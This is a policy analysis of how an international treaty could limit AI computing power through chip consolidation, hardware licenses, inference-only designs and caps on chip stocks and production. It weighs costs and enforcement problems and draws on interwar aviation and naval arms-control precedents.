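The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how states could gather their chips under a treaty much like MIRI's draft. Large data centers would stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Governments could locate the large sites in days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters would take longer, because the receiving sites might need new buildings and power. The website suggests doing this in stages, for example giving owners ten days to declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. A slower schedule would be easier to manage but give states more time to hide chips.

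Gathering chips from many small clusters into one site makes them easier to count and watch. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. The power switch helps only while the operator cooperates or inspectors control it. After a government has taken over the site, gathering the chips does not delay conversion to training and may speed it up, because the chips are already in a building that can link them.

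The main benefit of gathering the chips in fewer places is that other countries could respond faster to a violation. They would know where the chips were and would have fewer targets if they decided to attack. Gathering the chips in another country would cause a real delay, because the host could cut the power if the owner's government broke the agreement. Few governments would accept that arrangement for services their economies depend on.

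### Chips that need a license

A license is a digitally signed permission that runs out after a set time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature and slows down or stops if no valid renewal arrives. The renewal can come on a physical drive, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its license expires. The 2 million H100-equivalents in the low estimate would then have the computing power of 20,000, and the 15-day main run would take about four years. If no one could bypass this limit, it would delay a breakout far longer than any change to the network.

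The experiments and main run in the low estimate together take 30 days. If licenses lasted that long, an operator that had secretly prepared its site could expel the inspectors just after a renewal and finish the main run before the chips slowed down. Weekly licenses would prevent this, but a late renewal could then interrupt lawful services.

Licenses could also be more selective. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip, and suggests that future licenses could allow only particular models or approved jobs. Such a chip could serve users while blocking training. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favors limits that apply only when needed, because shutting a chip down completely would disrupt lawful work.

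*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that off-switches and hardware licensing both still need research and development. It cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years and spreading them widely enough would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Engineers could add licenses to existing chips sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years to put licenses in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. They think a state could very probably defeat these licenses, although security cameras might reveal the tampering as long as inspectors remained. A separate security processor in a sealed case would be stronger, and they think engineers could design and test one in less than two years. The book's website estimates that retrofitting security features would take one to two years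 if governments were already tracking the chips.

The delay depends on how long a state would take to break the lock. A government with specialist laboratories could open chips and alter their circuits, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this impractical for thousands of chips. If each chip took one technician a day, altering 400,000 in three months would take about 4,400 technicians. If the chips had a secret weakness added during design or manufacture, the state could unlock all of them much faster. The delay could therefore be years or almost nothing, and other countries might not find out which in time to respond.

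Who issues the licenses also matters, because the United States could order Nvidia to unlock chips if the company held the keys. Requiring both American and Chinese signatures would prevent this, but it would also let either country shut down the other's AI services by refusing to sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls remote shutdown politically speculative for this reason.

Software controls on AI services are not an adequate substitute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict inference and finds that commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

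### Changing what new chips can do

Manufacturers could build the interconnect limit into the chips, so that each one communicates quickly only with a small fixed set of others. An operator could not undo this by replacing cables. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing fixed sets of about 128 chips would take three to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip limits as speculative, its lowest rating.

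Fixed sets would delay training only if the outside links were slow enough. A proposal that grew out of a US government request for comment would allow links outside the set to carry up to 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, the 18-gigabyte update in the earlier example would take 18 seconds to send. Exchanging one every five minutes would make training only 6 percent slower.

A permanent limit of 1 MB/s would be much more effective, but a 671-gigabyte model would take almost eight days to load. A fast channel that only carries data into the set might solve this, because loading a model requires sending little data out. But the channel would also make it easy to send updated models to servers doing reinforcement learning.

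Inference-only chips would leave out the operations that training needs. Many current chips are specialized for inference but don't go that far. For example, the chip described in IEEE ComSoc's *Microsoft Maia 300 Accelerator Chip* is designed for efficient inference, which doesn't by itself make a chip unable to train. Scher and Thiergart note that Amazon's Inferentia, another inference chip, can be repurposed for training without much effort.

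They expect a chip that could not practically train to take at least two years to design and test, plus time for mass production. They also warn that it may be impossible to make one that a capable state could not adapt for training. Owners would lose flexibility, since the chips could not do even the small training runs that MIRI's draft permits and might run future types of model poorly. The chips could also still generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning, so a country would need fewer ordinary chips, which would only have to update the model.

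Older chips are the biggest obstacle to any measure that depends on new hardware. In the earlier example of flat chip sales, the computing power that a government could convert grows 2.6-fold in the two years after a limit begins, to 130 million H100-equivalents (by 8-bit speed). If inference-only chips took those two years to arrive and then accounted for every sale, they would still make up less than a quarter of the total a year later.

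## Capping civilian computing power

Limiting how much computing power anyone has is a more direct remedy than changing the chips. The caps below limit hardware, including hardware used only for lawful work, though writers on AI policy often use "compute cap" to mean a limit on a single training run.

| Cap | What it limits | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock | All AI chips, or all those that someone could convert to training | None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared |
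| New production | The computing power that factories add each year | Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
| Country share | What each country may make or buy | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*; the US government, for imports |
| Unmonitored clusters | The largest group of chips that inspectors do not watch | Scher and colleagues, at 16 H100-equivalents |

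Two other proposals set looser limits on processing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license above 10^17 FLOP/s and forbid speeds above 10^19, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both levels ten times higher. Measured by 16-bit speed, *A Narrow Path* would require a license above about 100 H100s and ban more than about 10,000, while *Keep the Future Human* would set those levels at about 1,000 and 100,000.

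### How low a stock cap would have to be

Suppose negotiators want a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, to take at least a year. Rearranging the run-time formula gives the number of chips that a violator could have:

N = C / (T × P × u)

T is the length of the run, here 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. With a 16-bit speed of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilization,

N = 5 × 10^26 / (3.16 × 10^7 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 40,000 H100-equivalents

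That is 1/400 of the chips running at the end of 2025 and about 1/1,000 of those likely to be running at the end of 2026. The industry sells that many in nine hours at the late-2026 pace of roughly 40 million a year.

The cap applies only to chips that a violator could convert. If slow links, licenses or inference-only designs put nine-tenths of the chips out of reach, the total could be ten times higher. Other assumptions matter as much:

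| Assumption | Chips that may be convertible | Total stock if a tenth is convertible |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Training at 8-bit precision, with the same utilization | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Utilization of 15 percent | 107,000 | 1.07 million |
| Three years later, if training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year | 11,900 | 119,000 |
| Three years later, if it improves threefold a year | 1,500 | 15,000 |

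To keep all 40 million chips in service, governments would have to make 99.9 percent of them unconvertible, and no measure now available comes close to achieving that.

Even a tenth may be too optimistic for reinforcement learning, because servers that can't pre-train a model can still generate attempts for it to learn from. Suppose a developer has kept its old model and wants to give it 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning. At 10 percent utilization, this would take 40,000 chips about 290 days. If generating attempts accounts for four-fifths of the work and lawful inference servers do that part, the 40,000 chips could finish the rest in about two months.

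However, the calculation covers only the main run, and a violator would also need chips for experiments. The next table applies different caps to the low estimate for regaining the old frontier, which assumes a larger run of 10^27 FLOP. The 30 days of experiments and main training scale inversely with the number of chips, while the other 51 days stay unchanged.

| Chips converted | Experiments and main run | Total |
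|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 days | 57 days |
| 2 million | 30 days | 81 days |
| 400,000 | 150 days | 201 days |
| 40,000 | 1,500 days | 4 years and 3 months |

The time in the first row is too short, because training steps have to run in order. Cutting a violator from 10 million chips to 2 million gains the other side less than a month, while cutting it from 2 million to 400,000 gains four months. A mild cap would therefore do little to slow a leading American developer, but it would do more to slow a country like China, where a large training run already needs a big share of the country's chips.

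A government can seize only the chips within its reach, so the limit of 40,000 could apply to each country separately. Twenty countries could then have 800,000 convertible chips in total. If allies trained a model together, negotiators would have to count them as one country, because they could combine their chips.

### Slowing production and dividing the total

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let its governing council limit the number of AI chips made each year, with the stated purpose of preventing a rapid breakout. It doesn't cap the total stock of chips. Factories could replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but no country could build up a surplus and then withdraw from the agreement.

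*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes production quotas for countries or blocs, which would divide them among their manufacturers through licenses. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its license or its supply of chipmaking tools. The plan follows the example of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need.

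Quotas would have to count computing power instead of chips. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average chip became about 20 percent more powerful in three months, so a quota on the number of chips would soon have allowed far more computing power than its drafters intended.

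Governments could control chip production sooner than they could apply most other hardware measures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they could monitor factories and limit chipmaking equipment now, and a full system of production controls is possible in the near term. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could even halt production, because so few factories make advanced chips and their memory.

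But a production cap works slowly. If every chip lasts five years, maintaining a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents (by 8-bit speed) takes 10 million replacements a year, a quarter of the late-2026 sales rate. A cap at that level would only hold the stock steady. Even if production stopped at the end of 2026, the roughly 29 million sold that year would still be working at the end of 2030. To cut the stock to 400,000 before those chips wear out, governments would have to destroy working chips or lock them away.

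Dividing the total between countries would be harder still. If countries shared 400,000 chips in proportion to the computing power they have received since 2022, the United States would get 288,000 and China 40,000. China would have little reason to accept a permanent seven-to-one disadvantage, and an equal split would give the United States little reason to agree.

In January 2025 the US government, acting alone, published a rule that would have limited most countries' imports of AI chips to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with exceptions for close allies and approved companies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. It was an export control, so it did not limit American holdings. By the formula above, 50,000 H100s could still complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in just under ten months.

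### Sixteen chips

The limit on unmonitored clusters in MIRI's draft is far stricter than any of these numbers, and some readers thought it needlessly so. Sixteen H100s at half their top 16-bit speed would take an absurdly long time to train a model like Grok 4:

5 × 10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or 1,981 years

Even if training methods improved tenfold, training would still take almost 200 years. By this reasoning, the drafters could safely allow 64 chips, which would need about 50 years.

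The calculation uses a target 500 times too high, since MIRI wants to stop training runs above 10^24 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, 16 chips would reach that limit in two years and 64 chips would reach it in six months. Someone could therefore break the ban using 64 chips that inspectors had no right to see.

Scher and colleagues also chose 16 for practical reasons. Few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. They expect even a limit of 16 to be difficult to enforce, though they would consider lowering it to eight.

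A violator could also link many small clusters. 2,500 clusters of 16 chips would contain the 40,000 chips in the stock calculation and could finish the Grok-sized run in a year, ignoring losses from training over slow connections. The original draft already prohibited this, because it counted chips working together over a network as one cluster. But inspectors who found a single site would see only 16 chips and an ordinary internet connection, and the owner could deny any link to the others.

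In April 2026, MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes that applies even to clusters below the processing-speed threshold. At 16 bytes per weight, a cluster at the limit can train a model with at most 80 billion weights.

Nvidia's H20 has only 15 percent of an H100's computing power but more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with 80. Under the original rule, an owner could have kept 106 H20s unregistered, with enough memory to train a model of more than 600 billion weights. The new rule lowers the maximum to 13, which together have the computing power of about two H100s. MIRI estimates that a violator would need five times as many sites as before, and someone would have to set up and maintain each extra site.

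The memory limit burdens lawful users, because answering requests depends heavily on memory. A university that bought memory-rich chips to run existing models would have to register them much sooner than one that bought H100s. This burden seems reasonable, because registration doesn't stop either university from using its chips.

The cluster limit would do less to stop research, because many new methods take fewer than eight H100s to develop. Capping each experiment's total computation would not help much more. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have blocked only about half of the new methods it cataloged.

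### What a cap would cost

By late 2026, any deep cut in civilian computing power would affect a large part of the public. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's stock-market filing. The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

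A stock of 400,000 H100-equivalents could not support businesses of this size. OpenAI alone used about twice that many for inference at the end of 2025. At an assumed $2.50 an hour each, 40 million chips would rent for about $880 billion a year, and the cap would remove 99 percent of them. The true loss could be larger, because users value many services at more than they pay, or smaller, because the remaining chips would go to the most valuable work and owners of idle chips would save on electricity.

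Much of the cost of a cap would fall on companies that were never likely to train a frontier model, such as those that run recommender systems or develop driving software.

Freezing computing power at its late-2026 level would be much cheaper, because everyone could keep the chips they had. Chip makers and data center builders would lose the most. If annual chip sales fell from 40 million to the 10 million needed for replacements, and spending on chips and data centers fell in proportion, investment would drop from about $1 trillion a year to $250 billion. The difference is roughly 0.7 percent of world output, enough to cause a recession in places that depend on the industry. Other investment would probably make up some of the loss over time.

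Services could also keep improving under a freeze. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, each unit of computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work in late 2026 as a year earlier. Gains from new hardware would come more slowly if owners replaced only a fifth of their chips each year. Those gains would also depend on chips with a lot of memory, which are good at generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

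The strictest production cap would be a complete ban on new AI chips. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this as a fallback in case inspectors can't track production or stop smuggling. The ban would sacrifice the useful work those chips could have done, and inspectors would still have to check that factories weren't making AI chips.

Whether a deep cut is justified depends mainly on how great the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent, the figure MIRI uses in its argument, could justify losing most of an industry to reduce that chance substantially, while someone who thinks the danger is remote could not justify even the freeze. Both would need to know whether cheaper measures can give enough warning time, because the only benefit of a cap is the delay it adds beyond what those measures provide.

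### German airliners and armed liners

Governments have limited civilian capacity for military reasons before. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force, and the Allies worried that civil aviation would replace it. According to the US State Department's record of a meeting at the 1919 peace conference, one speaker warned that Germany might be building "a strong offensive force" disguised as civil aviation. The German government was heavily subsidizing companies that were buying up old army aircraft.

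The Allies let Germany resume building civil aircraft in May 1922, but only below set performance limits. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922) reported that anything above them would count as military and had to be destroyed. France's air minister described the rules that summer in the same newspaper's *German Air Traffic*. They banned aircraft that could reach 170 kilometers an hour, carry more than 600 kilograms or fly without a pilot, and limited altitude and fuel. Factories had to declare themselves, and pilots and aircraft had to be registered. The British government confirmed in Parliament that German civil aircraft had to meet limits on power, altitude, speed, fuel and load (Hansard, 1923).

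These rules limited individual aircraft but not their number, and the French minister thought Germany could soon build a fleet of 5,000 to 20,000. They did restrict stocks of spare engines and parts to what civil aircraft strictly needed, which made it harder to prepare for a sudden expansion. A similar rule for AI would limit spare network equipment at inference sites.

The limits didn't last. The minister already called German aircraft construction in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Spain a delicate point, and companies such as Junkers and Dornier built aircraft abroad that they could not build at home. In April 1926, according to *An Air-Service Question*, Germany was pressing to let former air force officers work in commercial aviation. An agreement in Paris the following month lifted the performance limits. Germany announced a new air force in 1935, and the Junkers Ju 52, an airliner,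 served as one of its early bombers.

It is hard to know how much the rules delayed German rearmament, because Germany was also short of money and its government had agreed to disarm. But the rules show two ways a performance limit can fail. Companies moved work to countries outside the rules, and aircraft kept improving, so limits that had been tolerable in 1922 increasingly handicapped civil aviation. AI hardware improves faster than aircraft did, and an agreement that left out some countries would give companies the same way around it. Germany's limits were imposed after a defeat, whereas the United States and China would have to agree to theirs.

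The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), was a voluntary bargain among rivals. It limited battleships and other capital ships with three kinds of caps that have also been proposed for AI. Total tonnage could not exceed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty allowed new ships only as replacements, and no ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Countries had to make surplus ships unfit for combat within six months and finish scrapping them within 18.

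The treaty set no limit on the number, size or speed of merchant ships, although navies had armed many of them during the war. Article XIV instead banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime to be armed as warships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to six inches.

Countries did use their merchant ships for war. In August 1939 Britain requisitioned the liner *Rawalpindi*, fitted old six-inch guns and sent it on patrol. Two German battleships sank it in November. Converted liners were useful for patrols and escort duty but no match for real warships, so leaving merchant shipping alone had not undermined the limits on battleships. After leaving the treaty at the end of 1936, Japan went further and subsidized two fast liners designed for conversion into aircraft carriers. Both joined its fleet in 1942.

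A rule modeled on Article XIV of the naval treaty could be less of a burden than a cap on chips. An AI agreement could let data centers grow but ban preparations for converting them to training, such as storing fast switches near an inference site or rehearsing the change. This would place almost no burden on lawful users, and inspectors could respond to the preparations before any training began. It would help less with mixed-use clusters, which need no preparation, and the case for capping hardware is strongest for those. The naval treaty also had no inspectors and relied on shipyards being hard to hide, whereas a plan for requisitioning data centers is only a document and is easier to hide.

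### Hidden chips and falling costs

A cap limits only the chips that inspectors know about, so it favors whoever hides the most. Of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies, so many could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would account for much of the rest but leave roughly a million untraced. If one government had all of those, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 15 days at 40 percent utilization.

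Supporters of a cap can reply that hidden chips are just as dangerous without one. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If inspectors also track new production, a hidden stock can't grow and will slowly wear out. This is a good answer to the risk of a secret training run, but it is less convincing about the balance between countries, because 100,000 hidden chips would add 0.25 percent to a world stock of 40 million but 25 percent to a stock of 400,000.

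Falling costs can also weaken controls, even if the rules stay the same. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how a dangerous capability spreads after someone has shown that it is possible. Better hardware and algorithms make the capability cheaper to copy, so more people find it worth acquiring. Sytsma concludes that controls such as export restrictions delay this spread for a limited time and may not contain a capability permanently.

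A hardware cap would have to keep falling for the same reason. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the limit of 40,000 convertible chips would have to fall to 16 in about seven years. It would take about 19 years if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the rate MIRI's drafters expect under a ban on research. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. At the faster rate, it would go from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

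The draft agreement would let the head of the technical body lower the cluster limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. Negotiators could avoid repeated fights by writing a schedule of yearly reductions into the agreement and requiring a vote to block any of them, though they would still be asking users to give up more chips each year.

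Sytsma proposes that governments use the time to develop defenses against particular harms, and that they favor kinds of enforcement whose cost grows slowly as more people need monitoring. Production caps suit this kind of enforcement because inspectors can watch the same few factories no matter how many customers buy from them. Registering small clusters is a poor fit because the number of sites would multiply each time the limit fell.

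### The reserve as a deterrent

The last objection is that a large civilian base may help to keep the peace. If one country cheats, the other can use its civilian base to restart its program, and a government that expects this has less to gain from cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) illustrates the underlying problem with a game between the United States and China. When they play only once, each sabotages the other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Players have more reason to cooperate when they can punish cheating later, and a civilian base lets a country do this by restarting its program.

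The idea comes from the debate over nuclear disarmament. Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that countries could scrap their nuclear weapons safely if each kept the ability to rebuild them. Thomas Schelling replied in 2009 that such a world would be dangerously unstable, because a dozen countries might have plans to rebuild at the first sign of trouble, and each would fear that another would rebuild first.

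The objection is weaker if the cap applies equally to both sides. Suppose each country can convert 2 million chips and one of them cheats. The other notices when conversion begins on day 7, takes 40 days to check the evidence and decide, and restarts on day 47. Under the low estimate, the cheater finishes on day 81 and the responder on day 128. With a cap of 400,000 chips each, they finish on days 201 and 248. The responder is 47 days behind in both cases, but the cap gives it 154 days after restarting, instead of 34, to stop the cheater by other means.

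Hidden chips change this result. If the cheating country also has a million undetected chips, it beats the responder by 57 days when each side has 2 million declared chips, and by 154 days when each has 400,000. A deep cap would then leave the country that complied with it further behind.

How far governments can safely cut civilian computing power therefore depends on how many chips inspectors have failed to find. With around a million missing, a cap of 40,000 convertible chips per country would be reckless, even if voters and companies accepted it. Governments could start by freezing production at replacement level and banning preparations for conversion, then lower the cap as inspectors account for the missing chips.
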